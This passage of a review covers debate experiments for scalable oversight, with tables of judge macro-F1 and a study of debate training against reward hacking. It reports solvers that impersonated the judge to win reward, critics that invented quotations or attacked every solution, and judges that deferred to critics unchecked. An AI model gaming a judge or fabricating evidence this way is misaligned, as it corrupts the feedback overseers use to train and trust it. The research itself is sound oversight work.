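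AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that many AI judges had little to gain because they already knew the relevant facts. They also suspect that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large, though human judges gained despite probably facing the largest gap.

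Simpler aids have not helped people much either. Recchia and colleagues tested some on people who saw an answer the AI had chosen itself, and found no overall benefit.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem, and a copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family read the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. The study hid nothing from the judge and didn't force any model to defend a falsehood. It compared this debate with an open consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer without a critic.

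The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. An updated post in June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics. The table gives *macro-F1*, which is the average of one score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and another for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted all of them would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

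| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
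| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In the three of those rows that tested code or logic, the judge accepted incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain on code from 14 points to 7.3. Extra computing power does not explain that pair's gain, because adding a second consultant did not close the gap.

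Debate has a clear lead over the solution-only column, a harder comparison than consultancy, in just four rows. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when it saw the solution alone. Hearing the solver defend its work had made the judge less accurate, and debate only reversed that loss.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated success from failure in the code and logic tests. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critique instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held with the gpt-oss judge. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, it did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time when it heard only the solver, but 16% to 31% of the time when it also heard a critic. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because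 they tested only five pairs of models.

Their June update makes even the successful judges look less independent. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it. An expert who did this with the contract would be relying on the opponent's honesty, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

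Julian Michael raised two objections in a comment on the post. The first was that macro-F1 can favour a judge that splits its verdicts evenly between "correct" and "incorrect", even if it is only guessing. The second was that a critic free to agree is not an adversary, so the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues answered the first with ordinary accuracy figures, which also improved in all five successful rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. They accepted the second and plan to test zero-sum debate as well.

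Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful code and logic tests, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. In theory, each further exchange lets debate settle harder questions, but one was apparently enough for these tasks.

### Training debaters to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win debates about stories the judge could not see. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. Their judge was better calibrated than Khan and colleagues', but they still found that stronger speakers made judges significantly more accurate only in debate.

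Their debaters had to defend assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the model instead had to solve mathematics problems, which is closer to how developers would use debate. RLAIF stands for *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. In *reward hacking*, the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

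A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times and did not change during training. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The difference in peaks is small, but staying near the peak matters more, because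 a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

However, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting them rejected, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Its objections included both real gaps in the reasoning and quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but they think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

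They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals can therefore help when a judge is very weak and the critic has learned to invent evidence, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

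A smaller experiment produced worse judging. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, trained Qwen models on easier mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In their one run with this judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than consultancy. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed in the first and attacked in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

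The solver improved anyway, perhaps because a better solution still had a better chance of surviving the critic's objections. Judge accuracy and answer accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions during training. A misleading critic may be tolerable if users will see only the first answer, as Irving and colleagues proposed, but it would not be if the expert also relied on the verdict about each contract.

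It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) imitates training by sampling many solutions and choosing those that score best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing this way without a critic made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic fixed that, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics not trained alongside the solver were no better than no critic. The difference may arise because real training optimizes much harder for the judge's approval than choosing the best of ten or twenty samples does. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also used only 28 questions.

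### Which parts of the theory have these experiments tested?

The theorems about debate assume that one side can win by telling the truth and that both sides play to win. The experiments differ in which of these assumptions they test and which they build into their design.

| Experiment | Who chooses what to argue | Did the debaters train to win? | Why the judge is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The researchers | No | Cannot see the story |
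| Arnesen and colleagues | The researchers | Yes | Cannot see the story |
| Carro and colleagues | The researchers | No | Less knowledge or ability |
| Elasky and colleagues | Both debaters | No | Smaller or older model |
| Kenton and colleagues | The solver, but the critic earns more by objecting | Yes | Smaller model |

When researchers assign the sides, one debater always argues for the right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether a debater would choose to be truthful. Letting debaters choose their side tests this only if they have something to gain by lying. Of the experiments in the table, only the one by Kenton and colleagues both lets the solver choose its answer and trains it to win. They found that the solver became more accurate and learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers.

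Most of these experiments use the same model on both sides, so they assume the debaters are equally capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the models' strength and found that models with greater general capability were better judges, but not better at winning for the wrong side. They still assume that both debaters argue in earnest.

None of the experiments in the table tests arguments long enough to hide a flaw from both sides, as obfuscated arguments do. The debates by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, and Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150. A short quotation from a story or a failing test for a program usually settles the matter before an argument could grow that long. Irving's remark that later experiments were too weak to detect the problem therefore seems to apply to these five too. The 2020 debates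 between people that Barnes and Christiano described are still the clearest practical evidence of the problem.

No experiment seems to have compared debate with payment by a scoring rule on the same questions, either. Michael and colleagues came closest, but they used a scoring rule inside a debate. They scored judges with a logarithmic rule, minus a small penalty for each extra round, and debaters by the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to their answer. To compare the two methods, researchers would also have to reward a model for stating a probability with no opponent, and measure how often its answers were right for the same amount of the expert's time.
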